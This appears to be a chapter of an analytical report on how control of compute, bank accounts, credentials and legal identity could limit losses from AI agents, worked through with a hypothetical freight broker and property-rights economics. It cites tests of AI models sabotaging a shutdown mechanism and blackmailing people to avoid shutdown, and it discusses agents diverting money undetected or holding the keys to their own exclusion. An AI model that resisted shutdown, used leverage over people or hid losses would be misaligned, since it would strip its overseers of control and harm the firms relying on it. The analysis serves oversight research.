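# Control of compute, money and legal identity as a limit on AI agents

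## What AI agents need and who owns it

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, accounts or money to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. An agent told to restock a warehouse may compare suppliers, place the orders, pay the invoices and follow up on a late delivery before anyone looks at the result, whereas a chatbot waits for a new question after each answer. Businesses that delegate such work usually still own or rent what the agents need: computers, electricity, bank accounts and a legally recognised company.

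A business's control over the bank account and computers its agents use may matter a good deal if the agents turn out to serve it badly. Economists who study property rights argue that control over an asset gives its owner power over those who need it. A business that can shut its agents out of the account or the computers seems to have this power, and could perhaps limit its losses even where training had failed to prevent the problem and supervision had missed it. Whether this works depends on what agents need, who holds each of those things, and whether the holder can and will take them away.

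### Principals, agents and unfinished instructions

In economics and law, an agent is someone who acts for somebody else, called the principal, as a manager acts for shareholders. An AI agent's principal is the person or organization it should act for.

Agency loss is the difference between what the principal would get from a perfectly faithful agent and what it actually gets. Suppose a company would earn $400 on a job if its agent bought at the best available price, but earns $250 because the agent overpays. The agency loss is $150. If instead a snowstorm raises every supplier's price and the profit falls to $100, there is no agency loss, because a faithful agent would have done no better. The loss is calculated the same way whether the agent misreads its orders, follows a goal that nobody intended, or is tricked by an outsider.

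An incomplete contract is an agreement or instruction that does not say what to do in every situation that may arise. In practice, nearly every contract is incomplete. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares this to a problem in training AI, where developers must specify in advance which behaviour to reward but cannot foresee every case. Users' instructions leave further gaps. For example, the paper cites an order to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, which does not specify what to sell, what risks to take or whom the agent may mislead.

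Most gaps are more ordinary than that. In October 2026, for example, C.H. Robinson, a large American logistics company, described its new agents for ocean freight. A customer may ask the company to move goods from a factory in Germany to a retailer in Chicago without naming a port. An agent then uses the pickup point and past shipping data to suggest Hamburg, Bremerhaven or Rotterdam, along with the inland route. The software fills in a decision the customer left open, which is usually what the customer wants.

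Principals usually limit agency loss by monitoring the work and by setting incentives that reward good work. Both methods carry over to AI agents imperfectly. Designers might build agents with no inclination to shirk, as Hadfield and Koh note, which would make much of the usual monitoring unnecessary. But they also stress that current training methods leave an agent's goals opaque, so that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing", and that agents may find ways to cheat that people cannot detect. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which a language model trained to write insecure code also began to give advice unrelated to code, which its training had not asked for, including a suggestion that a user with marriage troubles try hiring an assassin. This raises the question of what protects a principal when monitoring and incentives have both failed.

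### A freight broker and its agents

US law, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2011), defines a freight broker, for example, as a person (which includes companies), other than a trucking company or its staff, that sells or arranges transport by truck for pay. The broker owns no trucks. It matches shippers with carriers and earns the difference between what the shipper pays and what the carrier charges.

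This imaginary broker uses AI agents for three jobs. One agent reads a shipper's email and quotes a price, say $2,400. Another finds a truck and books it for $2,000. After the goods arrive, a third checks the carrier's invoice and pays it. The staff set general policy and handle complaints. Agency loss can occur at each step. The first agent might quote a price below cost, the second might book a truck for $2,150 when a suitable one was available for $2,000, and the third might pay a forged invoice, which would cost the firm the whole amount.

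Much of this already exists. C.H. Robinson (2026) reported in March that hundreds of connected agents work across its operations, on tasks including pricing, orders, securing trucks and invoicing, and that they deliver a quote in 32 seconds and process an order in 90. An earlier company release put the volume at 5,500 truckload orders a day. These figures all come from the company's own publicity. In slides from May, C.H. Robinson (2026) said that an account team sets and maintains the pricing strategy, the agent works out the quote and emails it automatically, and the team gives feedback afterwards.

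The imaginary broker owns its customer contracts and controls its bank account and the cloud account through which it rents computers. It rents the AI model from a vendor, the company that holds the model and sells access to it. The broker is the deployer, the organization that uses the agents in its own business.

It also holds a registration with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, the federal trucking regulator. *Property broker surety bond or trust fund* (2026), a rule in the eCFR, the online text of US federal regulations, requires a registered broker to keep a $75,000 bond or trust fund, which pays shippers and carriers if the broker fails to carry out its contracts. If paid claims push the security below $75,000, the bond company or bank must tell the regulator within two business days. The regulator then notifies the broker, which has seven business days to restore the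 sum, settle the claims by other means or show that the report was a mistake. If it does none of these, it faces suspension. A payment agent that left enough carriers unpaid could therefore get the firm's registration suspended, leaving the pricing and booking agents with no lawful business to do.

Most firms have not handed over as much as this broker has. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June, found that 40 percent of respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said they were scaling agents, meaning that they had moved past pilots in at least one business function. That was up from 27 percent a year earlier, while the share among smaller organizations stayed at 22 percent. In EY's survey of 1,754 senior leaders, released in December as *Organizations with connected AI agent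 controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), 41 percent said their organizations let agents make or approve material business decisions, 21 percent let them start financial transactions and 19 percent let them sign and execute contracts. EY asked only larger organizations that already use agents, and relied on their own reports. PYMNTS, a publisher of payments research, found more caution in November. In its study, 89 percent of large US companies use agentic AI, but just 20 percent would let agents complete tasks with approval or act independently. Only 37 percent of McKinsey's respondents said AI of any kind had contributed to operating profit. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and nine in ten reported no effect on jobs or productivity over the previous three years. AI developers are further along. Anthropic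 says its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). But after an outside review, the nonprofit METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a summary by one of Anthropic's founders in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

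### What the agents run on

An AI agent needs its model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces and that a computer must load to run the model. It also needs the computing power to do this, called compute, and credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys that let software into an email system, a booking site or a bank. Its other needs are the same as any business's.

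| What an agent needs | Who usually holds it | The freight broker's position | What stops without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The vendor; for an open-weight model, anyone who has downloaded it | Rents access from the vendor | The model, and so all three agents |
| Compute | Vendors and cloud companies; some deployers own machines | The vendor's machines run the model; the broker's cloud account runs the software around it and stores the records | The model, or the agents' link to their records and tools |
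| Energy | Power companies and data-centre operators | Pays for it indirectly, through its model and cloud bills | The machines, once backup power runs out |
| Credentials | The deployer, together with whoever runs each system | Issues them to its agents and can cancel them | Quotes, bookings and payments, though the model still runs |
| Money | The deployer, through its bank | Controls the account | Payments to carriers at once; the model and the cloud account when their bills fall due |
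| Legal identity | The deployer, as a registered company | Holds the contracts and the broker registration | Lawful trade in the firm's name |
| Premises | Data-centre operators and landlords | Rents an office; owns no data centre | The machines inside |

The broker directly controls only part of this list. It can cancel credentials, freeze payments and close its cloud account. It cannot turn off the vendor's data centre, but it doesn't need to, because it can stop its own agents from using the service. The vendor can refuse service to the broker and to every other customer.

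Legal identity differs from the other things agents need because agents don't have one that could be taken away. Courts use people's birth registrations and companies' registered names to identify who is bound by a contract. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents have no comparable registration yet. If lawmakers wanted to hold agents themselves liable in court, they would also have to ensure that agents held assets in their own names that a court could seize. For now, when the booking agent reserves a truck, the contract is in the broker's name.

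How much a principal gains by taking something away from an agent depends on which harm it wants to stop, so the last column matters as much as the second. An agent can do nothing without weights or compute. Without access to the bank, the payment agent is useless, but the pricing agent can still send quotes below cost, and customers may hold the firm to them.

### The claim and its four premises

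Withdrawal means cutting an agent off from an asset it needs. Suppose a booking agent has made a run of bad bookings that the vendor's training did not prevent and the broker's checks missed. The broker can still cancel the agent's credentials the same day, which stops it from booking anything and so prevents losses from new bookings. The claim is that a principal's power to withdraw assets sets a residual bound, a limit on agency loss that remains after monitoring and incentives have failed. In economic terms, the bound rests on residual control rights, the right to decide how an asset is used where no contract or law has settled it.

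The claim needs four premises, and each concerns a particular agent and a particular asset.

1. The agent needs the asset.
2. The agent cannot get the asset, or something that would do instead, from anywhere else.
3. The principal can exclude the agent from the asset without the agent's help.
4. The principal will notice that something is wrong and be willing to act.

In this section, an agent needs a resource only if the harmful activity requires it. The payment agent needs the bank account to pay a forged invoice, but it doesn't need the broker's office, so the lease on the office gives the broker no control over the agent.

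"Elsewhere" includes any replacement that would let the same harm continue, not only an identical copy. If the broker closed the cloud account an agent was using, the agent might carry on from another computer if it had working credentials there. Similarly, an agent cut off from one model might run on another.

The words "without the agent's help" concern who operates the controls. If the broker's staff can log in to the bank's website and remove the payment agent's access, the broker can exclude it without the agent's help. If the broker has also put an agent in charge of its passwords and permissions, the staff may have to ask that agent to remove the access, and the access may be its own.

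A principal can miss every bad decision and still see that the business is in trouble, so the premise about noticing is consistent with the claim's assumption that monitoring has failed. The broker may not know which of last month's bookings were overpriced, or why, but it can see that its margin has halved, or hear from a carrier that has waited sixty days for its money. The premise requires only a rough signal of that kind, early enough to be useful. The principal must also be willing to respond, which is a separate matter from knowing. A broker with 300 loads on the road and nobody left on the staff who remembers how to book a truck may know that its agents are losing it money and still leave them running until Monday.

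All four premises must hold for the same asset. If the agent could replace the cloud account, and the broker could not get into the bank account without the agent's help, then neither asset limits the loss, even though three of the four premises hold for each. One asset for which all four hold is enough to limit any harm that depends on it, so the broker does not need every asset in the table.

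## Residual control rights: why owning an asset gives power over those who use it

Economists linked control of an asset to power over its users when they tried to explain why some companies buy their suppliers while others only sign contracts with them. They argued that ownership matters because contracts have gaps, and the owner of the asset decides what happens in those gaps. If a contract could cover everything, it would hardly matter who owned the supplier's factory, because the buyer could write down what it wanted and pay for it. Schmitz, an economist at the University of Cologne, describes this property-rights approach as the leading explanation in modern economics of why some transactions take place inside firms and others in the market. One of its founders, Oliver Hart, shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for his work on contracts.

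### Who decides what a contract leaves out

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) separate the specific rights over an asset, which a contract spells out, from the residual rights, which are all the others. In their simplest example, a publisher contracts with a printer for a certain number of copies of a book. If the publisher later learns that another print run would be profitable, and the contract doesn't mention one, the owner of the printing press decides whether it happens.

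The publisher could have asked for a clause about reprints, but usually there are too many possible clauses. Grossman and Hart imagine a power station beside a coal mine that burns the mine's coal. The boiler works badly if the coal is impure, but coal can be impure in many ways, and a contract that dealt with each of them would cost too much to write. Later the trouble turns out to be, say, too much ash. If the power station owns the mine, it can order the miners to dig where there is less ash, whereas if the mine owns the power station, it can have the boiler altered to burn the ashy coal. By buying the mine, the power station gets the right to decide about ash and any other problem that nobody has thought of yet.

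Grossman and Hart turn this into a model with two dates. At the first date, the two sides sign a contract that settles who owns what and very little else. Each side then puts effort or money into the relationship in ways that no contract can specify. By the second date, it is clear what the contract left out, and the two sides bargain over it. Grossman and Hart assume that bargaining costs nothing and that both sides know the same facts, so the two sides always reach the best joint decision, and ownership changes only how they share the proceeds.

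How the two sides divide the proceeds depends on each side's outside option, which is what it would get if it stopped dealing with the other. A printer who owns the press has a better outside option than one who works on the publisher's press, because the owner can use it to print someone else's book. In the model, each side receives its outside option plus half of whatever the deal adds.

In Grossman and Hart's theory, an owner's power comes only from control of the asset, not from better monitoring. They assume that a company learns nothing extra by owning its supplier, because it could arrange to audit an independent supplier just as it would audit a subsidiary. The theory is therefore relevant to a principal whose monitoring has already failed.

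### A dispatcher and a customer list

Suppose a freight brokerage works with a human dispatcher, and both need the same asset, a list of customers. Grossman and Hart point out that in insurance, an independent sales agent owns the client list, while an employed agent does not.

The brokerage and the dispatcher will together earn $60,000 from next year's business. If the dispatcher first spends $30,000 on learning to handle refrigerated freight, the two will earn $100,000 instead. The training adds $40,000 and costs $30,000, so it is worth doing. But they cannot write a contract that specifies the training, and the dispatcher has to pay for it and then bargain over the extra income.

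If the brokerage owns the list, it could earn $20,000 from it without the dispatcher, who would earn nothing without the list. Before training, a deal adds $40,000 to what the two could make separately, and the dispatcher gets half of that, $20,000. After training, a deal adds $80,000, and the dispatcher gets $40,000. The dispatcher doesn't train, because training costs $30,000 and would bring in only $20,000 more.

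Now suppose the dispatcher owns the list. Working alone, the dispatcher could earn $20,000 from it, or $60,000 after the training, while the brokerage would earn nothing. A deal adds $40,000 in either case. The dispatcher gets half of that plus what they could earn alone, which comes to $40,000 without the training and $80,000 with it. Training raises the dispatcher's earnings by $40,000, so the dispatcher trains.

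| Owner of the list | Dispatcher's share, untrained | Dispatcher's share, trained | Gain | Cost of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brokerage | $20,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| The dispatcher | $40,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 |

Both rows follow from one formula:

dispatcher's share = ½ × (joint earnings + dispatcher's outside option − brokerage's outside option)

The column for the untrained dispatcher shows the power that ownership gives. The work and the joint earnings are the same in both rows, and nobody has lost access to the list. But the dispatcher earns $20,000 less when the brokerage owns the list, because the brokerage could refuse access to it.

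Giving the list to the dispatcher isn't always better. If the brokerage also had to invest, perhaps in finding new shippers, it would have less reason to do so without the list. Grossman and Hart conclude that when decisions about an asset matter a lot to one side and hardly at all to the other, the side that cares should own it. When both sides care, every arrangement discourages someone from investing, and the best one does the least damage.

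The numbers also depend on how people bargain. In 1998, Chiu and, separately, De Meza and Lockwood published versions of the theory with different bargaining rules. Under one such rule, an outside option matters only if it pays more than an even split of the total. An untrained dispatcher who owned the list would then get $30,000, half of $60,000. A trained one would get $60,000 by threatening to work alone, since that pays more than half of $100,000. The $30,000 gain would only equal the cost of the training, so the dispatcher would no longer have a clear reason to invest in it.

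### Ownership as the right to exclude

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, treat ownership of an asset as a single right, the right to decide who may use it. An owner can decide, for example, who works on a machine or who sees a client list. Hart and Moore argue that this right is enough to give an owner influence over people, even though nobody can own people.

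Their example is a luxury yacht with a chef, a skipper and one possible customer, a tycoon. The chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine worth 240 to the tycoon and nothing to anyone else. The skipper is easy to replace, but if the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs the agreement of both the skipper, who controls access to the galley, and the tycoon, the only person who will pay for the cuisine. An equal three-way split gives the chef 80, which doesn't cover the cost. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef bargains only with the tycoon and gets 120, so the chef learns the cuisine.

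Hart and Moore then let the skipper invest as well. For another 100, the skipper can study the local islands and plan a better route, which adds a further 240. If the chef owned the yacht, the skipper would have to share that 240 with both the chef and the tycoon, and would not bother. If the tycoon owns it, the chef and the skipper each expect 120 and both invest. The tycoon should therefore own the yacht despite investing nothing, because neither of the others can earn anything from their new skills without the tycoon. (For similar reasons, Hart and Moore find that no more than one person should hold a veto over an asset.)

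People who will need an asset later generally act partly in the interest of whoever controls access to it, because this improves their bargaining position. Hart and Moore also explain why employing people differs from buying a service. An employer can dismiss one worker and keep the others and the machines, while a customer of an independent firm can only stop dealing with the whole firm. A broker that uses AI agents is in both positions, because it can shut out its booking agent and keep its pricing agent, but with the vendor it can only stop buying the service.

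All this assumes that owners can keep others from using their assets. Hart and Moore say in a footnote that they assume people can enforce the ownership they have agreed on, and they rule out secret transfers of assets. *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* criticises theorists in this branch of economics for implicitly assuming perfect enforcement, when in practice it costs money to measure and protect an asset, and other people may capture some of its uses.

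Grossman and Hart also assume that carrying out the owner's decisions takes no special skill and that many subordinates could do it, so none of them can refuse or argue about terms. This is reasonable for a mine, but less so for a company that has put one AI agent in charge of all its passwords. Such a company may have the right to decide without the effective power to do so.

Holmström (1999), in *The Firm as a Subeconomy*, objects that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. The objection matters in practice for a company with AI agents, because a company can act only through people. The broker owns its payment account, but in practice the power to exclude an agent from it belongs to the few staff who have the login and the authority to use it. If they leave and nobody replaces them, the broker still owns the account but has nobody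 to exercise that power.

### What carries over to AI agents

The theory is mainly about incentives to invest, and an AI agent doesn't pay for its own training. The vendor does, and the deployer may also spend money adapting the agent to its business. Those companies may well hold back on investing for the same reason as the dispatcher. But the claim that withdrawal limits agency loss depends only on the power to exclude, not on any prediction about investment.

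The claim also goes beyond the theory in another way. In Grossman and Hart's model, the two sides always reach an agreement, and the threat to stop dealing affects only its terms. A principal who relies on withdrawal must be prepared to carry it out, and the model doesn't show how long that takes or what can go wrong. Withdrawal also costs money. A brokerage that shuts out its untrained dispatcher earns $20,000 from the list, instead of the $40,000 it would have received as its share of a deal.

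Workers and AI agents differ most in who owns their skill. The property-rights approach concentrates on physical assets, as *An Economist's Perspective on the Theory of the Firm* explains. *The Firm as a Collection of Assets* (Moore, 1991) starts from the view that human skill is inalienable, meaning that nobody can buy or sell it, so one person influences another by controlling physical things. *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (Hart and Moore, 1994) applies this idea to lending. An entrepreneur who borrows money cannot make a binding promise to stay with the project. Since the project may be worth much less without the entrepreneur, the entrepreneur's ability to leave limits how much debt an investor can expect to collect.

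Unlike a human worker, an AI agent cannot leave and take its skill with it, because most of that skill is in the model's weights, which a company can own, store and rent out. A vendor that stops an agent keeps the weights and can start another copy the same afternoon, whereas a brokerage that dismisses a trained dispatcher loses that person's knowledge of refrigerated freight.

Suppose the trained dispatcher were a program and the brokerage could run an identical copy at no extra cost. The brokerage could then replace the program without losing any output, so the brokerage's outside option would be the full $100,000. Under the formula, the program's share would be ½ × ($100,000 + 0 − $100,000), or nothing.

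But if the broker wants to replace a booking agent that keeps choosing unreliable carriers, a fresh copy of the same model with the same instructions will probably choose them too. Hadfield and Koh raise a similar concern that, across the economy, copies of one agent in many firms could make the same mistakes at the same time. To fix the problem, the broker needs a different model, different instructions or a person. Any of these may do the job less well at first, so the broker's outside option is worth least when its agent is faulty.

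Copying also undermines an owner's power to exclude others. Hart and Moore's formal model requires that, however the people involved are divided into two groups, at most one group can control a given asset. A yacht meets this condition, but an AI model's weights may not, because somebody with a copy can run it whatever the original owner does. If copies are in circulation, the power to exclude has to rest on something that only one group can control at a time, such as a particular computer or a bank account.

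### When central ownership is better

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) use the property-rights theory to ask how AI changes who should own a firm's assets. They start from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planning cannot work because the knowledge it needs is scattered among the people on the spot. For example, a café manager knows things about what the neighbourhood likes to eat that the franchise's headquarters does not.

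Their basic model has a headquarters and two local managers, each of whom runs one asset, such as a café. Either headquarters owns both cafés or each manager owns one. The comparison depends on two numbers, λ and α. λ is at least 1 and measures how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters directs the cafés together. α is between 0 and 1. A manager's extra effort has some value when the manager works with headquarters and a single café, and α is the fraction of that value the manager could still achieve alone.

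The parties divide the income by the Shapley value, a rule that Hart and Moore also use. It imagines the parties joining the business one at a time, in every possible order, and pays each of them the average of what they add on arrival. A manager joins last in a third of the orders, when all the assets are available whoever owns them. In a sixth of the orders the manager joins straight after headquarters, and the extra effort is worth λ times as much if headquarters owns both cafés. In the other half, headquarters has yet to join, and the manager's effort earns something only if the manager owns the café. Central ownership therefore gives the manager the stronger incentive if

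λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns both cafés. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's first proposition is that central ownership produces more in total whenever λ exceeds 1 + 3α. If a manager could achieve a fifth of the value alone, central ownership would produce more only if coordination made the manager's effort worth more than 1.6 times as much.

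The result reverses if the manager cannot pass local knowledge on to headquarters. Headquarters can do nothing with a café without that knowledge, so owning the building gives it no added incentive and takes one away from the manager. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI increasingly turns such knowledge into data that headquarters can store and use. They give the early example of Mrs. Fields Cookies, which in the 1980s used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to promote and when to hand out free samples.

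Their other proposition in favour of central ownership concerns attention. Suppose there are N managers and headquarters can keep track of only K of their assets. Assuming that the managers are alike, central ownership is better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and α again at a fifth, central ownership is justified only if λ exceeds about 2.5 when headquarters can follow five cafés, or about 1.24 when it can follow all ten. AI that reads more information at once raises K, the number of cafés headquarters can follow, and so makes central ownership easier to justify.

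Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they rest on strong simplifications, such as the assumption that λ is the same for every combination of assets. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list reasons why decisions might stay local, including rare situations with little data, delays in communication, and laws that require a human to decide. They find rising concentration in American industry and link it to information technology, but they describe this evidence only as consistent with their theory. Most of it is also older than today's AI agents.

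If Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right, companies will bring more of their assets under central ownership, and a single decision could then cut their agents off from more of what they need. However, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect contracts to stay incomplete even among machines, since nobody can foresee every situation, and they suggest that AI agents working far from headquarters may need residual control rights of their own. A company that granted such rights might get faster decisions, but it would give up some of its power to exclude those agents.

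### Could a cleverer contract replace ownership?

The property-rights models assume that people cannot write a contract about future events but can calculate how much each ownership arrangement will earn them when those events occur. Hart and Moore insist that these assumptions are consistent, although they appear contradictory. Someone may be able to predict how much a decision will be worth without being able to describe every possible decision in a legal document.

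Maskin and Tirole challenged this in 1999, in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*. They argued that people who can predict what they stand to gain should be able to write a contract that leaves the details to be filled in later. The brokerage and the dispatcher could agree on a $15,000 bonus for useful training, without saying what the training is. Each later reports whether the dispatcher has done it, and both pay a large fine if the reports differ. With the bonus, the dispatcher gains $35,000 from training that costs $30,000, and so trains even though the brokerage still owns the list. The brokerage ends up with $45,000 instead of $40,000. Workable schemes are more elaborate, but they depend on similar penalties.

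Hart and Moore replied in the same year, in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, that such schemes fail if the parties can renegotiate. If their reports differ, both sides stand to lose money, so both would gain by cancelling the contract and sharing what they save. Because they know this in advance, the threat of a fine no longer makes them report honestly. Economists have continued to argue about whether parties can bind themselves not to renegotiate.

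For a company with AI agents, this matters most in its dealings with the vendor. Both can sign contracts and pay penalties, so a well-designed contract might give the company much of the protection it would get from owning the weights. The agent has no money to forfeit and no legal capacity to sign, so the threat of a fine will not make it report honestly. Even if Maskin and Tirole are right about people, contracts are a poor substitute for control over an AI agent.

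### Does an AI agent bargain at all?

The dispatcher accepts $20,000 because the alternative is nothing, and the dispatcher wants money. An AI agent may not want anything that a broker can offer or take away. Hadfield and Koh report mixed evidence on whether language models have preferences in the economist's sense. In some experiments the models chose as if they were maximising a consistent goal, but other researchers dispute that their preferences are stable. AI agents behaved much as standard theory predicts in one bargaining experiment, and in another some obtained much better deals than others. All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and Hadfield and Koh warn that findings about one generation may not hold for the next.

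A more basic doubt is whether training an AI system is enough like writing an incomplete contract. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) made this comparison, and Hadfield and Koh later took it up. Both training and contracts leave some situations uncovered, but what happens in those situations may differ. When a human dispatcher gets an offer that the rules don't cover, such as a very cheap truck from a carrier with no record, the dispatcher can ask the manager or demand a bonus for the extra risk. An AI agent may simply book the truck because its training has filled the gap, without any bargaining between the two sides.

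People can also choose an AI agent's goals more freely than they can choose a human employee's. Hadfield and Koh note that a principal often does better with a negotiator who is less desperate to reach a deal, and that developers could in principle build one. A broker might want such an agent to haggle with carriers. But if the agent is also indifferent to losing its own access, the broker can't influence its behavior by threatening to withdraw that access.

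Withdrawal can still stop an agent that doesn't bargain, but the broker can't deter it by threatening withdrawal. Fear of dismissal may keep a human dispatcher behaving well for years, but an agent with no such fear will continue any harmful behavior until someone cuts it off, and withdrawal can then prevent only later losses.

An agent that does care about keeping its access might be easier to deter, but it would also have a reason to resist losing it. Hadfield and Koh cite tests from 2025 in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. In the theory, blackmail is a form of bargaining because it increases the owner's loss from excluding the agent. If the untrained dispatcher could do $15,000 of damage when leaving, the brokerage's outside option would fall from $20,000 to $5,000, and the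 dispatcher's share would rise from $20,000 to $27,500, even though the brokerage would still own the list.

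## How much loss the power to withdraw assets can rule out

A broker that can shut out its agents will not always want to, because doing without them costs money. Suppose the freight broker earns $100,000 a month when its agents work faithfully. If it shut them out, it would have to spend $120,000 once on hiring, training and new software, and its staff could then earn $40,000 a month by telephone and email. Suppose also that the agents start to divert money, and the broker can see from its accounts how much. Diversion here means any shortfall from what faithful agents would have earned for the broker, whether the agents send the money to a stranger or waste it.

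### The broker's floor

Over the next 12 months, the broker could earn 12 × $40,000 − $120,000 = $360,000 without its agents, an average of $30,000 a month. If it keeps them while they divert d dollars a month, it earns 12 × ($100,000 − d). A rational owner keeps them as long as this is at least $360,000, so it tolerates open diversion of up to $70,000 a month and shuts them out if they take more. The broker can therefore count on a floor of $30,000 a month.

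In general:

tolerated diversion = F − A + S/T

floor = A − S/T

F is the firm's monthly earnings with faithful agents, A is its monthly earnings without them, S is the one-off cost of switching, and T is the number of months over which the owner compares the two.

| Cost of switching | Spread over 12 months | Open diversion tolerated each month | Floor each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
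| $120,000 | $10,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| $240,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| $480,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

A switch that costs $480,000 would use up everything the broker could earn in a year without its agents, so the broker would have no financial reason to shut them out even if they took the whole profit. It could still close the business to stop them running up debts, but the power to withdraw assets would no longer protect any of its income.

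The floor depends on how far ahead the owner looks as well as on the cost of the changeover. An owner who looks only three months ahead spreads the $120,000 over three months, at $40,000 each, which brings the floor to zero. Over two years, the floor is $35,000. The broker might also be able to switch to another vendor's agents instead of going back to the telephone. If the new agents earned $90,000 a month after the same $120,000 changeover, spread over one year, the floor would rise to $80,000 and the broker would tolerate diversion of only $20,000 a month.

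These figures describe the worst case, in which the agents take everything the owner would tolerate. If the two sides instead bargained and evenly split the gain from working together, the broker would keep $65,000 a month.

### Hidden diversion and sudden losses

The floor protects the broker only against diversion it can detect. If the booking agent overpays by $150 on each of 200 loads a month and nobody notices for four months, the broker loses $30,000 a month, or $120,000 in all, before it has any reason to compare staying with leaving.

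An agent may also be able to take or destroy something valuable all at once. If the payment agent can send money from an account holding $200,000, it could empty the account in an afternoon, and cutting off its access the next morning would not recover the money.

The residual bound is the most the principal can lose in total if it withdraws the assets as soon as it can see that this would pay:

residual bound = T × (F − A) + S + m × h + K

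Here m is the number of months diversion goes undetected, h is the amount hidden each month, and K is the value of what the agent can take or destroy at once. T now starts when the broker discovers the problem, so if the broker needs another week to act, that week's losses count too.

For the broker, the open part comes to 12 × $60,000 + $120,000 = $840,000. Adding $120,000 of hidden diversion and the $200,000 account gives $1,160,000. Faithful agents would have earned $1,600,000 over the same 16 months, so the broker keeps at least $440,000.

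The broker can lower this total without knowing anything about the agents' goals. It could reduce K by leaving less cash in the account the payment agent uses, or reduce m by comparing a sample of bookings with market prices every month. But the terms are not independent. If the agent could also delete the customer records, the staff might earn only $10,000 a month without the agent, and the floor would fall from $30,000 to zero even though switching would still cost $120,000. Backups that the agent cannot reach therefore protect the broker's outside option as well as the records.

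### Losses that fall on other people

The bound covers only the broker's own losses, because a self-interested owner considers only its own earnings. Suppose the pricing agent wins business by promising delivery dates that no carrier can meet. Shippers lose $150,000 a month in spoiled goods and idle factories, but the broker still earns its $100,000, so it has no financial reason to stop the agent even though it could.

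*Law-Following AI*, an article on the legal design of AI agents, warns that as agents improve, they will be more able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. Some of these acts would harm the principal, but others, such as defrauding the principal's competitors, might make it richer.

The law can make the owner take harm to others into account. If courts made the broker pay $80,000 of the shippers' losses each month, it would keep only $20,000 a month by using its agents and would do better to shut them out. This works only as far as the shippers can prove their losses and the broker can pay. The $75,000 bond that a US broker must hold would cover half of one month's harm in this example. No payment fully makes up for a death on the road, so limiting the broker's loss does not limit the danger to other drivers.

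### Threat and incapacitation

An agent that knew the broker's figures and wanted to keep its access would stop at $70,000 a month. The threat of withdrawal would then work without the broker ever having to carry it out. *Refining MAIM*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) analysis of how states might deter one another from dangerous AI development, defines deterrence as attaching penalties to an action to make it less attractive, and losing access would deter only an agent that cares about keeping it.

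Withdrawal can also work by incapacitation, making the agent unable to continue. If the booking agent openly diverts $90,000 a month and is indifferent to the consequences, the broker can cancel its credentials and earn an average of $30,000 a month from then on. The broker's floor is therefore the same whether or not the agent cares about the consequences, but if the agent is indifferent, the broker actually has to pay the switching cost.

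Economists have studied when the threat of dismissal stops human employees from shirking. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, start from a labour market in which anyone who loses a job can find another at once, at the same wage. Being fired is the worst penalty for shirking, and workers lose nothing by it, so they all shirk. Firms respond by raising wages. When every firm does this, they hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment means that fired workers lose wages while they look for another job.

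In their model, a worker makes an effort only if

q × (value of the job − value of being unemployed) ≥ e,

where q is the chance of being caught shirking in a given period and e is the cost of the effort. If a worker saves effort worth $500 a month by shirking and has a 10 percent chance each month of being caught, the job must be worth at least $5,000 more to the worker than unemployment. If the chance of being caught falls to 5 percent, the difference must be $10,000. Schlicht (1985), in *Dismissal vs. Fines as a Discipline Device*, a comment on their paper, notes that dismissal "must bite" to be an effective threat.

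It is unclear what an AI agent would lose by being dismissed. If the broker cancels its booking agent's credentials, the vendor still runs the same model for other customers. *How to Count AIs*, a law article on identifying agents, points out that agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and that what looks like one agent is often several running copies of different models. A threat against one copy might not matter to the others. Even if the agent cared about its access, weak monitoring would weaken the threat, because an agent that expects to escape notice has little to fear. Incapacitation depends less on monitoring because the broker needs to detect a problem only once, although detecting it late makes the loss larger.

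The comparison with employees also shows how the power to withdraw assets could fail. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research on dangers from AI, notes that employers may rely on their power to end a contract when an employee does not respond to correction. It then describes a hypothetical employee crafty enough to prevent dismissal through legal technicalities or by manipulating colleagues. The right to dismiss neither deters nor incapacitates such an employee, so it gives the employer little protection.

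### Power as dependence

In the broker's formula, the agents can take more when the broker finds it harder to replace them. The sociologist Richard Emerson gave a general account of this kind of power. According to Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, one party depends on another more when it cares more about something the other can provide, and less when it can get that thing elsewhere. Any assessment of dependence must include what the alternatives cost. A's power over B, which he defines as the amount of B's resistance that A could overcome, is equal to B's dependence on A:

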